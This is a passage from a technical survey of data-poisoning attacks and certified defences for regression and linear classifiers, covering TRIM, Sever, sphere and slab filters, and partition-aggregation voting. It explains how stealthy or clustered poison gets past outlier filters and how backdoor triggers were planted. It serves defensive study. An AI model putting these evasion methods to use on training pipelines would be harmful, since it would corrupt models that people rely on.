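Jagielski and colleagues argue that real data usually violate all of these assumptions, including low rank. Of the three methods, they ran only Chen's, so their direct evidence is limited to that one.

They also attacked older methods from robust statistics, which look for outliers. Their poisoned records keep every value within the range of the clean data, and one version of the attack starts from records with the same mean and covariance as the training set. A defender who searches for unusual feature values therefore finds little, even though the forged response values all pull the model in a harmful direction.

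The experiments used three datasets: doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, interest rates on loans, and house prices. With at most 20% of the training set poisoned, the mean squared error rose to as much as 155.7 times its original value. Under LASSO, a standard form of regression, 20% poisoning changed the predicted Warfarin dose by at least 139% for half the patients and by at least 359% for a tenth of them. At 8% poisoning, the change for half the patients was still 75%. Poisoning had less effect on the loan data, perhaps because a linear model already fitted them badly.

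Some defences increased the error. In one case, Huber regression, which reduces the influence of large residuals, raised it to 3.28 times that of an undefended model. RANSAC, which fits models to random subsets of the data and looks for one that most of the data agree with, helped, but its error was still 4.66 times that of the unpoisoned model.

### TRIM and what its theorem leaves open

Jagielski and colleagues' own defence, TRIM, uses residuals to decide which points to train on. The defender supplies n, the number of points believed to be clean, and the algorithm proceeds as follows:

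1. Pick n points at random and fit a regression to them.
2. Compute the residual of every point in the full training set under this model.
3. Keep the n points with the smallest residuals and refit the model to them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops falling.

Neither refitting nor reselecting can raise the loss, and there are finitely many sets of n points, so TRIM always stops.

The guarantee applies to the choice of n points and model with the lowest loss. That loss is at most L, the loss of a model trained on the clean data alone, because the clean data are one possible choice. At least n − m of the chosen points are clean, and the squared errors of these clean points add up to at most nL. Their mean squared error is therefore at most L/(1 − r), which is 1.25L when there is one poisoned point for every five clean ones. The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of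 the clean data or where the attacker puts the poison.

However, the bound covers only the clean points that remain in the chosen set. Suppose the insurer has 980 ordinary policies with claims of 80 each and 20 clinics with claims of 5,000 each. The attacker adds 20 fake clinics with no claims. A model that predicts zero for clinics now fits 1,000 points perfectly, as does the true model, so the defender has no reason to prefer either. If the defender picks the wrong one, the bound still holds because the error on the retained clean points is zero, but the prediction for every real clinic is off by 5,000. With 19 fake clinics, only the true model would fit 1,000 points perfectly.

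Jagielski and colleagues extend their result from the retained points to the whole clean dataset by assuming that the error on the two is close when r is small. This reintroduces something like resilience, the condition that no small group of clean points has much effect on the answer. The assumption is doubtful here because the discarded points are the ones with the largest residuals.

TRIM may also miss the best choice of points, because it finds only a local minimum and no efficient algorithm is known to guarantee the global one. Still, in the 2018 experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, its error was never more than 1% above that of the unpoisoned model for either type of regression they report. They gave TRIM the correct number of poisoned points as an input.

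Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, point out that TRIM could take exponentially many rounds in the worst case, although Jagielski and colleagues never needed more than a few dozen. Their own defence, Proda, fits models to many small random groups of points, so that at least one group is almost certainly free of poison. For each model, it then selects the n points closest to that model, and it keeps the set with the lowest error. A defender who doesn't know the poisoning rate can assume 20%.

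Proda also scales poorly to high dimensions, because each group must contain more points than there are features. At 20% poison, 29 groups of five points reduce the chance of having no clean group to 1 in 100,000. The full house-price data have 275 features, so the same odds would require more than 10²⁷ groups of 276 points. Wen and colleagues tested the defences on at most eight features per dataset.

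### Poison close to the regression line

TRIM works when poisoned points have larger residuals than clean ones. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested attacks that avoid large residuals. Their attacker balances damage against the risk of detection, and the stealthier versions keep poisoned points roughly within the ordinary scatter around the clean regression line.

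A simple example shows why this can make TRIM worse than no defence. The regression has no features, so the model is a single constant, and the clean responses are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attacker controls 20% of the data and sets every poisoned response to 1. An undefended model settles at 0.2. TRIM, set to discard exactly 20%, computes residuals from about 0.2 and keeps all the poison, which is only 0.8 away. It discards clean points instead, mostly from the low side, which moves the model further up. After several rounds the model settles at about 0.44, more than twice the undefended model's error.

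Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found this pattern on real data. Their four datasets covered loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and appliance energy use, with 253 to 9,868 training examples. Poison made up 0% to 45% of the training set, and they averaged each result over ten random splits. The attacker knew the training data and the model but not the defence. Against the stealthiest attacks, most of the defences, which included TRIM, Huber regression and Sever, gave a higher test error than no defence at all. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, for example below 15%.

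Stealthier attacks raised the test error of an undefended model less. The experiment put defences that discard points at a disadvantage, because Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set them to reject 40% of the data whatever the true poisoning rate. At 5% poison, such a defence discards at least 37% of the clean points, so some of the harm probably comes from a wrong assumption about the attacker's budget. That can't explain all of it, because in a synthetic test where TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points, it still began to miss some at around 24% poison.

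BayesClean is a defence that doesn't require knowing the poisoning rate. It fits a Bayesian regression, which estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and rejects points whose responses are too far from the prediction relative to that uncertainty. Poison tends to increase the estimated uncertainty, so BayesClean rejects points less readily as the amount of poison grows. It beat most of the other defences when poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data, but no theorem limits the damage poison can do to it. A defence that used a small set of trusted examples also did well, except on the Boston housing data, where it had only eight of them.

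### Sever: filtering gradients

Most models learn by following gradients. The gradient of an example's loss is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise that loss fastest. Training stops when the gradients average to roughly zero. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Sever*, apply the filter for robust means to these vectors instead of to the data:

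1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute each example's gradient at the trained parameters.
3. Run one round of the bounded-variance filter on the gradients. If it removes any examples, return to step 1. Otherwise, return the model.

If training stops at bad parameters, where the clean gradients still average to some nonzero vector g, the poisoned gradients must be cancelling g. As in mean estimation, a small fraction of points can do this only by adding a lot of variance in the direction of g. If Sever stops only when the variance is at most of order σ², the length of g is at most of order σ√ε.

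The theorem makes this precise under strong contamination. Let f_i(w) be the loss of example i at parameters w, and F(w) the expected loss on fresh clean data. The theorem requires a set containing at least a 1 − ε fraction of the examples such that, at every w the learner might return:

- the covariance of the gradients ∇f_i(w) over this set is at most σ² in every direction;
- their average is within σ√ε of the true gradient ∇F(w).

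Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns parameters from which no small step within the permitted region can reduce F by more than γ + O(σ√ε) per unit distance, where γ allows for the base learner stopping slightly early. This bound does not grow with the number of parameters.

The bound on the covariance of clean gradients has to hold beyond the region near the right solution, because the attacker influences where training ends and the filter has to identify clean gradients there too.

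A small slope is useful when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), because the loss is then flat only at its minimum. If the permitted parameters lie within a region of radius R, the expected loss is within order (σ√ε + γ)R of the minimum. If the loss also curves upward at a rate of at least ξ in every direction, the excess loss is of order (σ²ε + γ²)/ξ, so halving the attacker's budget roughly halves the excess loss.

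For linear regression, the condition on gradients becomes a condition on features. Suppose the response is w*·x + e, where w* is the vector of true weights and e is independent noise. The gradient is then x(x·(w − w*)) − xe. Because it contains products of pairs of features, bounding its variance requires bounded fourth moments of the features. Diakonikolas and colleagues assume this, and that the features' average squared size is at most 1 in every direction. They don't need the features to be independent or sub-Gaussian, which is a large improvement on the 2013 assumptions. The error in the weights is of order √ε, but the proof requires about d⁵/ε² examples for d features, or 4 trillion for 100 features at ε = 0.05, ignoring constants.

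For logistic regression and support vector machines, which separate two classes with a boundary, about d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The clean data must not cluster around any hyperplane. Even then, the guarantee bounds the excess loss only to order ε^(1/4), where ε^(1/4) is about 0.47 at ε = 0.05.

Sever did better in experiments than these figures suggest. Diakonikolas and colleagues added 10% poison to a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 3,084 training examples. Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on the original data. On Enron emails with 1% poison, a spam classifier protected by Sever had an error rate of at most 7.34% across the attacks they tried. The alternatives ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%, and the error rate without poison was 3%.

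With 3% of the data poisoned, Sever's worst error on the emails rose to 13.53%. Most of the 48 attacks did little harm, but six succeeded because some poisoned emails had zero gradient at first. A support vector machine gives zero gradient to any example it classifies correctly by a wide enough margin, so Sever could not detect these emails until it had removed others and retrained. A third round of filtering reduced the error in all six cases to at most 7.4%.

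These experiments used a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed fraction of points for a fixed number of rounds, while the theorem covers the version with a variance threshold and random removal. The simplified version also needs an estimate of the poisoning rate to set how many points to remove.

### Why deep networks are harder

Diakonikolas and colleagues write that Sever can handle non-convex models such as neural networks, and the main theorem allows them, but they tested Sever only on linear models. The theorem also guarantees much less for a network, because a network's loss can be flat at parameters that predict badly, so a small slope no longer implies a small loss.

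The covariance condition is also hard to establish, because a network's gradients depend heavily on its current weights. For example, in a toy network that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b, the gradient with respect to a under squared loss is (abx − y)bx. When the weights are large, doubling both makes this gradient about eight times larger and its variance about 64 times larger, so no finite σ works for all possible weights. A defender can restrict the weights to a bounded region, but σ must then cover the worst point in that region, and a large σ lets more poison through. Measuring the gradients during training doesn't establish the condition either, because it covers only the weights that training visited, and some of the measured gradients may come from poison.

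The required sample size also grows with the number of parameters. With gradients scaled so that σ = 1, the proof requires on the order of d/ε examples, where d is now the number of parameters. For a network with 10 million parameters and ε = 0.01, that is about a billion examples, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also tested small networks with two hidden layers. On the loan data, the defences did worse overall on these networks than on linear regression, though with the same fixed 40% rejection rate.

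Even for linear models, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that real gradients often vary greatly in a few directions and little in the rest. A single σ must then be large enough for those few directions, which leaves the attacker room to distort the gradients in all the others. They suggest training a network to produce roughly independent features and then running Sever on those. The defender would still need to keep the poison from influencing the features, perhaps by training the network on separate data that the attacker could not tamper with.

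## Outlier removal for linear classifiers: a certificate and the attacks that tested it

The theorems behind Sever and the robust mean leave out constants, so a defender can't use them to calculate an error rate for a particular spam filter. Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate gives actual numbers for defences that discard outliers and then train a linear classifier.

The classifier is a support vector machine. It computes a weighted sum of an example's features, θ·x, where θ is the vector of weights and x the features, and predicts +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Training minimises the average hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), where y is the example's label. The loss is zero for an example on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the example moves from there towards the wrong side and further into it. A misclassified example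 has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never below the error rate. If the average loss is at most 0.07, the error rate is therefore at most 7%.

### The sphere and the slab

The defence uses two filters, both based on the centre (the mean) of each class. The sphere filter discards an example that lies too far from the centre of the class on its label. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centres. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the centres, an example labelled +1 passes both filters when

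‖x − μ₊‖ ≤ r and |(x − μ₊)·(μ₊ − μ₋)| ≤ s,

where r and s are thresholds. The rule for the other class is the same with the centres swapped. The feasible set contains every labelled example that passes both.

The sphere alone is a weak filter when there are many features. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, a typical clean point lay 100 from the centre. If the centres of spam and legitimate mail are only 5 apart, an attacker can place a message labelled "spam" so that it lies far beyond the centre of legitimate mail but still within 100 of the spam centre. The slab filter blocks this because it measures distance only along the line between the two centres.

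### From test loss to a computable bound

The defender wants to limit the loss on fresh data after the worst possible attack. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this quantity with one they can compute, in three steps:

1. Replace the loss on fresh data with the average loss on the n clean training examples. This is an assumption.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned examples that pass the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only increase the total, and the step is always valid.
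3. Suppose that the defender trains on all the clean examples, including those the filter would have discarded. This is also an assumption.

The trained model now minimises the same total that the attacker is trying to maximise. The worst case is the minimax loss,

M = max over poison in the feasible set, of min over θ, of (clean loss + poison loss)/n,

where both losses are sums over examples. Computing M directly would mean searching over every possible set of poison. But swapping the maximum and the minimum gives an upper bound that is much easier to compute. For a fixed model, the attacker can do no better than to put all εn poisoned examples at the single feasible point with the highest loss. So M is at most

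U(θ) = (average clean loss at θ) + ε × (highest loss of any feasible example at θ),

and this holds for every θ. If even one model fits both the clean data and every feasible example well, then the trained model, which has the lowest total loss, must have a low total too.

Suppose every clean message has a single feature, which is 2 for spam and −2 for legitimate mail, and the filter accepts anything within 1.5 of its class centre. The worst feasible message labelled "spam" has a value of 0.5. At θ = 2, this message and all the clean ones have zero loss, so U is zero and no amount of poison can do harm. If the filter instead accepts anything within 3, a message labelled "spam" can have a value of −1, which is on the legitimate side. U is now lowest at θ = 0.5, where the clean messages still have no loss but the worst poison has a loss of 1.5. With 30% poison, U is 0.45.

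In this second case, the trained classifier would still get every clean message right, because the entire 0.45 is loss on the poison. The bound in step 2 is close to the real harm only if the model fits the poison.

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To find a low value of U, Steinhardt and colleagues start with all weights at zero and repeat the following steps, once for each poisoned example in the budget:

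1. Find the feasible example with the highest loss under the current model.
2. Compute U for the current model, and remember the lowest value so far.
3. Record the example, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the clean loss plus ε times the loss on that example.

The lowest U is the certificate. The recorded examples form a candidate attack, and a model trained on them and the clean data has a total loss of at most M. M therefore lies between this loss and the certificate, and a small gap between them shows that no other attack could raise the total loss much further.

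The gap is at most the algorithm's average regret per step, where regret is how much more loss its sequence of models incurs than the best single model would have. For this algorithm, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√(εn), ignoring constants, so the two bounds converge as the dataset grows.

The certificate requires a convex loss and a fixed feasible set. With a neural network, an attacker might push training into a bad local minimum, and the upper bound would no longer hold.

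### How safe the two assumptions are

If a model overfits, its loss on clean training data may differ substantially from its loss on fresh data. An attacker could look for poison that leaves the model accurate on the training set and inaccurate elsewhere. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this if there is enough data. Suppose the weight vector has length at most ρ and every example has length at most R. The theorem that Steinhardt and colleagues cite then implies that, with 95% probability, the two losses differ by at most about 0.028ρR on a training set of 13,007 examples, the size of MNIST-1-7, their set of handwritten ones and sevens. At ρR = 2.5 this bound is 0.07, which is as large as their certificate for the dataset. So unless the weights are very small, the assumption that the two losses are close relies on them being closer on real data than the theorem guarantees.

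A stricter limit on the weights makes this assumption safer but leaves fewer models to choose from when minimising U, so it can only raise the certificate or leave it unchanged.

The assumption is less secure for Dogfish, a set of dog and fish photographs with 1,800 training images and 2,048 features. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked an undefended classifier on this dataset with 3% poison. The error was 6.5% on the clean training images and 31.8% on the test images. The attacks had access to the test images and overfitted to them, so the error on new images would probably be lower. Still, a certificate that limits only the training loss would miss this kind of damage.

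The other assumption is that any harm the filter does by discarding clean examples can be ignored. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their filters with strict thresholds, set at the 70th percentile of the clean data. Suya and colleagues found that, with no poison present, using both filters raised the error from 1.2% to 2.4% on MNIST-1-7, from 0.8% to 1.2% on Dogfish, and from 2.9% to 3.2% on the Enron emails. These averages are small, but most of the harm may fall on one group, such as legitimate messages in a minority language, just as the insurer's filter removed the clinics.

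### What the certificate showed when the centres were known

With 30% added poison, the limits of 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish are for an idealised filter that knows the true class centres. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The algorithm's own attack was stronger than two simpler ones, one that copied clean examples with the opposite label and one that adjusted poisoned examples by following gradients. A defender who had tested only the simpler attacks would have underestimated the possible damage.

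Text was much easier to attack. On IMDB, the set of film reviews where the error rose from 12% to 23%, the attacker had to add only 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean ones, even though the filter used the true class centres. The features are counts of 89,527 words, most of which are barely related to whether a review is positive. Each irrelevant word adds to the typical distance between a review and its class centre without moving the two centres apart. The filter's sphere must therefore be larger, which gives the attacker more room to place poisoned reviews.

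The certificate is also less precise for text. A real message contains each word a whole number of times, but enforcing this restriction makes the search for the worst example very slow. Steinhardt and colleagues dropped it when computing the upper bound, so the bound also covers attacks using messages with fractional word counts. On both IMDB and the Enron emails, there was a large gap between this bound and the best attack they found, and the true worst case could be anywhere in between.

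### Estimating the centres from poisoned data

No real defender knows the true class centres. If a defender estimates them by averaging each class in the training set, the poison affects the filter as well as the classifier.

Suppose the two classes are equally large and the attacker puts all its poison at one point in one class. At ε = 0.3, the poison makes up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of that class, so the estimated centre moves 37.5% of the way towards the poison. The sphere filter keeps points within r of this new centre, so the poison can be up to r/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6r from the true one. At ε = 0.03, the same calculation gives only 1.06r.

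Moving a class centre also rotates the line between the two centres, so the slab filter measures distance in the wrong direction. In Steinhardt and colleagues' attack, this let the poison lie far beyond the opposing class. With 30% poison, the error rose from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

With up to 5% poison, both datasets were still safe. On MNIST-1-7 the computed limit on the training loss was 0.12, so the error should be at most about 12%. This certificate is less rigorous than the one for known centres. The poisoned examples now affect the feasible set together, so the algorithm has to choose them jointly. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that at most four distinct points are enough, but they search at random for the most damaging way to divide the poison among those points, and the search can miss it.

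The result for known centres is therefore most useful for showing when a filter is likely to fail. If an attack succeeds against a filter that knows the true centres, as on IMDB, a filter that has to estimate them is unlikely to do better. But the 7% certificate for MNIST-1-7 doesn't apply to a filter that estimates the centres, since the same amount of poison then caused a 40% error. A defender could estimate the centres from data the attacker can't change, or use a robust estimate of the mean, though the robust estimate would again require assuming bounded variance.

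### Poison that looks normal one example at a time

Few attackers could supply 30% of a training set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, limited the attacker to 3% and tested five filters, all of which learn what is normal from the poisoned data:

- The sphere filter discards examples far from their class centre.
- The slab filter does the same along the line between the centres.
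- The loss filter trains a model on all the data and discards the examples that fit it worst.
- The subspace filter finds a small number of directions that account for most of the data, and discards examples that lie far outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter discards examples that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each filter removed 5% of each class. The attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, but not which filter the defender would use, so Koh and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it did substantial damage against every filter. Their strongest attack raised the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Another attack raised it from 1% to 8% on Dogfish and hardly affected MNIST-1-7. This fits the earlier certificates, which gave useful guarantees for the two image datasets at low poisoning rates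 but not for the two text datasets.

All five filters assume that a harmful example looks unusual when judged by itself. That assumption failed because the attacker can coordinate its examples. A tight cluster of poison defeats the nearest-neighbour filter even if it is far from all the clean data, because every example in it has close neighbours. Clustering also helps against the loss filter, because a model is more likely to fit many similar examples than one isolated example, which makes their loss low. The subspace filter can fail similarly if the cluster affects the directions that the filter treats as normal.

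The sphere and slab filters are harder to manipulate, since 3% poison barely moves the class centres. But on the text datasets their feasible set was large enough to contain very harmful examples, so the attacker could stay inside it. Koh and colleagues found that the sphere filter was essential, because an attacker can change the model arbitrarily without a limit on distance. The slab filter reduced the error by a few percentage points, and the subspace and nearest-neighbour filters contributed almost nothing.

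Koh and colleagues prove that clustering the poison doesn't necessarily make it less damaging. If the defender trains a two-class support vector machine or logistic regression, and the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex, then an attacker using copies of just one example per class can produce any model that it could produce with varied poison, up to rounding the number of copies. Discarding exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because near-copies have almost the same effect.

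A better detector of odd examples might not solve the problem either. Koh and colleagues point out that, for many natural distributions, even a perfect model of the clean data would not stop an attacker from skewing the data's averages. In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, only the variance of the whole group revealed the poison.

### How 3% of the data can cause 20% more errors

The attacks on Enron added about seven percentage points of error for each percent of poisoned data. This is possible because the hinge loss has no upper limit, so one poisoned example with a loss of 20 counts as much as 20 clean examples with a loss of 1. The model may then accept many mistakes on clean data to reduce the loss on a few poisoned examples. If training could directly minimise the number of mistakes, an attacker who controlled a fraction ε of the data could add at most ε/(1 − ε) to the error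 on the clean training examples, or about 3.1 percentage points at ε = 0.03. But minimising mistakes is computationally hard, so learners use a convex substitute such as the hinge loss.

A bounded loss would limit this effect. Koh and colleagues suggest it as a possible defence, but note that such a loss is not convex and could let the attacker steer training towards a bad solution.

On Enron with the sphere filter, stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, generally made the attacks more damaging, even though it limits the influence of any one example. A model with small weights has trouble fitting both the poison and the clean data, so its errors on clean data increase. Steinhardt and colleagues rely on regularisation to keep training loss close to test loss, so a defender who increases it to make the certificate's assumption more likely to hold may also make the classifier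 easier to poison.

Testing against known attacks can make a defense look stronger than it is, as happened with the loss filter. When the defender used this filter, an improved version of the 2017 attack raised the error on Enron only to 10%. Koh and colleagues then required the poison to have a low loss under the model they wanted the defender to learn, and the error reached about 24%.

### Which datasets resist poisoning

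Both studies found that some datasets were much easier to poison than others, and suggested that the number of features and the distance between classes might explain the difference. Suya and colleagues examined this directly, starting with a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each example is a single number, and the two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The attacker can add points anywhere between −u and u.

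They prove that the best attack uses only the two ends of this range, with the labels that disagree most with a correct classifier. The outcome depends on whether this attack can reverse the classifier.

Suppose the class means are −2 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1. On clean data, the average hinge loss is 0.08 for the correct classifier and 3.00 for the reversed one. A poisoned point at distance u on the wrong side of the boundary adds a loss of 1 + u under the correct classifier and none under the reversed one. With 3% poison, training selects the reversed classifier once 0.03 × (1 + u) exceeds 2.92, or when u is above about 96. The error then jumps from 2.3% to 97.7%. If u is smaller, the attacker can only shift the boundary slightly, and the error rises from 2.28% to 2.36%.

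Moving the class means to −0.5 and 0.5 makes the reversal much easier, since u only has to exceed about 27. So this kind of classifier is robust when the classes are far apart relative to their spread and the permitted range is small. The proof allows only weights of 1 or −1, but a real learner could also choose a weight near zero, so these thresholds illustrate the mechanism and aren't predictions.

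For data with many features, Suya and colleagues prove only an upper bound on the error after the best attack. For the hinge loss, the bound is the loss of the clean model (the one the defender would have learned without poison) plus ε × (1 + the width of the permitted region), where the width is measured along the clean model's weights. This has the same form as U(θ), with θ set to the clean model.

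To test whether these properties matter on real data, they ran four strong attacks on several datasets, with 3% poison and no filter. The attacks did about equally well on any one dataset, but the results differed greatly between datasets. The table gives the most damaging attack on a support vector machine. Separation, spread and region size are all measured along the direction of the clean model's weights. Separation is the distance between the class means, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and region size is the width of the permitted region.

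| Dataset | Error without poison | Increase with 3% poison (percentage points) | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ region size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
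| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The two ratios separate the robust datasets from the vulnerable ones well, unlike the error without poison. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of emails closest to the boundary, the classifier became almost perfect on clean data but stayed just as easy to poison.

The ratios are less reliable for predicting the exact damage. Dogfish has a higher ratio of separation to spread than the pair of fours and nines, but attacks do slightly more damage to it. The Adult dataset also fits the pattern only because the table leaves out test examples that the clean model already misclassifies. With those included, its ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although its error increases by only 3.2 points. Suya and colleagues argue that leaving them out is reasonable when measuring new errors. The table has only seven rows, including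 three pairs of digits and two versions of the same emails, so it is limited evidence for a general rule.

They also changed the properties artificially. On MNIST-1-7, they let poisoned pixels be up to ten times brighter than the maximum for a real image, which enlarged the permitted region without changing the clean data. The increase in error grew from 2.4 to 15.6 points. In another test, they replaced examples far from the boundary with copies of examples near it, which reduced the separation relative to the spread. The increase in error grew to 8.1 points, but the ratio of separation to region size also fell, so the test doesn't isolate one cause.

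### What this means for filters and features

These measurements also explain when the sphere and slab filters help. On MNIST-1-7, the filters cut the error added by 10% poison from 7.7 points to 1.0. They nearly doubled the ratio of separation to region size and left the ratio of separation to spread unchanged. On Enron, they made the permitted region far smaller, raising the ratio of separation to region size from 0.01 to 0.11, but 3% poison still added 25.6 points of error because the two classes of email overlap too much for a smaller region to be enough.

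A defender may be able to improve separation by changing the features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features from neural networks trained on clean images. With deeper networks or longer training, both ratios rose and the same amount of poison did less damage. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. However, the networks' training images included trucks and ships, which a defender can't always arrange. When the researchers left those images out, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for separation relative to spread and −0.90 for separation relative to region size.

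Resistance to the known attacks doesn't prove a dataset is safe. For an undefended classifier with 3% poison, Suya and colleagues computed approximate upper limits on the error of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached only 3.6% and 8.7%. They suspect the limits are too high, because the hinge loss can be much larger than the error rate. But the attacks weren't optimal either. On Enron, several did less damage when given more poison, which would never happen with an optimal attack.

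## Limits on how many examples the attacker changes, and by how much

The certificates for linear classifiers depend on how far apart the classes are and how closely training loss tracks test loss. A defender who can't be sure of either can instead assume a limit on how many examples the attacker poisons. If at most 100 of 50,000 training examples are poisoned, the defender can train in a way that keeps any 100 examples from deciding the outcome. The guarantee then holds for any clean data and any content the attacker puts in those 100 examples.

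### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced a simple defence of this kind:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, which is a number that depends only on that example's content, and use it to assign the example to one of many disjoint groups, called shards.
2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. To classify a new input, let every model vote, and return the class with the most votes.

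Adding or deleting one example alters one shard, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leader is ahead by at least 2k + 1 votes, k additions or deletions cannot alter the prediction.

Suppose a company sorts customer messages into folders and has 100,000 labelled messages in 1,000 shards of 100. For one new message, 700 models vote for "complaint", 250 for "question", and 50 for other folders. The gap is 450, so the largest k with 2k + 1 ≤ 450 is 224. After 224 changes the vote could be as close as 476 to 474, and "complaint" would still win, but a 225th change could produce a tie.

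These changes are additions and deletions. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the original leaves one shard and the new version may land in another. The company is therefore safe against 112 replaced messages. A replacement counts as one change if the example is sure to stay in its shard, for instance when the attacker can change only labels and the defender assigns shards by text alone.

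The argument requires that nothing else connects the shards. If the company assigned messages to shards in order of arrival, one extra message could move all the later ones to different shards. Each model must also depend only on the contents of its shard, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples before training and fix the random seeds. They also corrected an existing training program that scaled each shard's images by constants computed from the whole training set, which could have let a single poisoned image influence every model.

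The defender can compute this certificate from data that may already be poisoned, whereas Steinhardt and colleagues' certificate takes the clean examples as input. If the clean dataset differs from the defender's by at most k changes, models trained on it would have chosen the same class by vote. That class may still be wrong, so Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the prediction is both correct and certified.

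The same reasoning covers inputs that contain a trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this holds only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

### What small shards cost

An attacker who controls half the shards can always win the vote. With m examples per shard, the defence can therefore never certify against changes to more than 1/(2m) of the dataset. For shards of 100 examples, this limit is 0.5%. Certifying against 5%, which the robust mean estimators can handle, would require shards of fewer than ten examples, and few tasks can be learned from ten examples.

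Levine and Feizi tested their defense on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the number of training examples an attacker can add or delete while certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset and training examples | Shards | Accuracy of one shard's model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
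| MNIST, 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB, 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Digits are easy to learn from a few dozen examples, so the defence can tolerate changes to almost 1% of the data. On CIFAR-10 it tolerates 9 changes in 50,000, or 0.018%. Splitting the data into more shards raises the maximum number of changes the defence can certify against, but each model then trains on less data. The weaker models disagree more, which narrows the winning margin. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the loss of margin outweighed the higher maximum.

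Wang and Feizi tried a larger task, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model was 52.5% accurate. The vote was 35.9% accurate with three shards and 18.3% with 16, even though 16 shards can certify against at most eight changed images. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 shards, on an easier version of the task in which the classifier may name 100 classes and is right if one of them is correct.

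Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made the shard models narrower as their number grew, and training with 16 shards took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 for the single model. But classifying the 50,000 test images took 119 seconds instead of 15.

One suggested rule for choosing the number of shards is to divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples needed to learn the task to the desired accuracy. A defender can estimate the second number by training one model on a small part of the data. The rule is cautious, since voting can make up for weak models. On MNIST, voting among models that were right half the time gave the correct digit 93% of the time. But on the 1,000-class task, with 16 shards, voting raised accuracy only from 10.9% to 18.3%.

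The certificate is also conservative because it is calculated as if one poisoned example were enough to control a shard's vote. Wang and Feizi planted a large, visible trigger in 32 of the 1.28 million images. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% of the time against 16 shards, even though 16 shards can certify robustness to at most eight poisoned images. Each shard contained about two of the poisoned images, which was often too few for a model to learn the trigger, although they made up the same share of the shard as the 32 did of the full dataset. With 128 poisoned images, this protection had largely disappeared, and the attack succeeded 95% of the time against a single model and 84% of the time against 16 shards.

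Some defenses give each model more training data without enlarging the dataset. *Deep Partition Aggregation* includes a variant for attackers who can change only labels. Each model trains on all the images but uses labels only from its own shard. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 shards, this raised accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and the median test image was safe against 392 changed labels. However, the guarantee fails if the attacker can also add or alter images. *Improved Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* covers this stronger attacker. It cuts the data into smaller pieces and combines copies of them into larger, overlapping training sets.

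### Certificates for generated text

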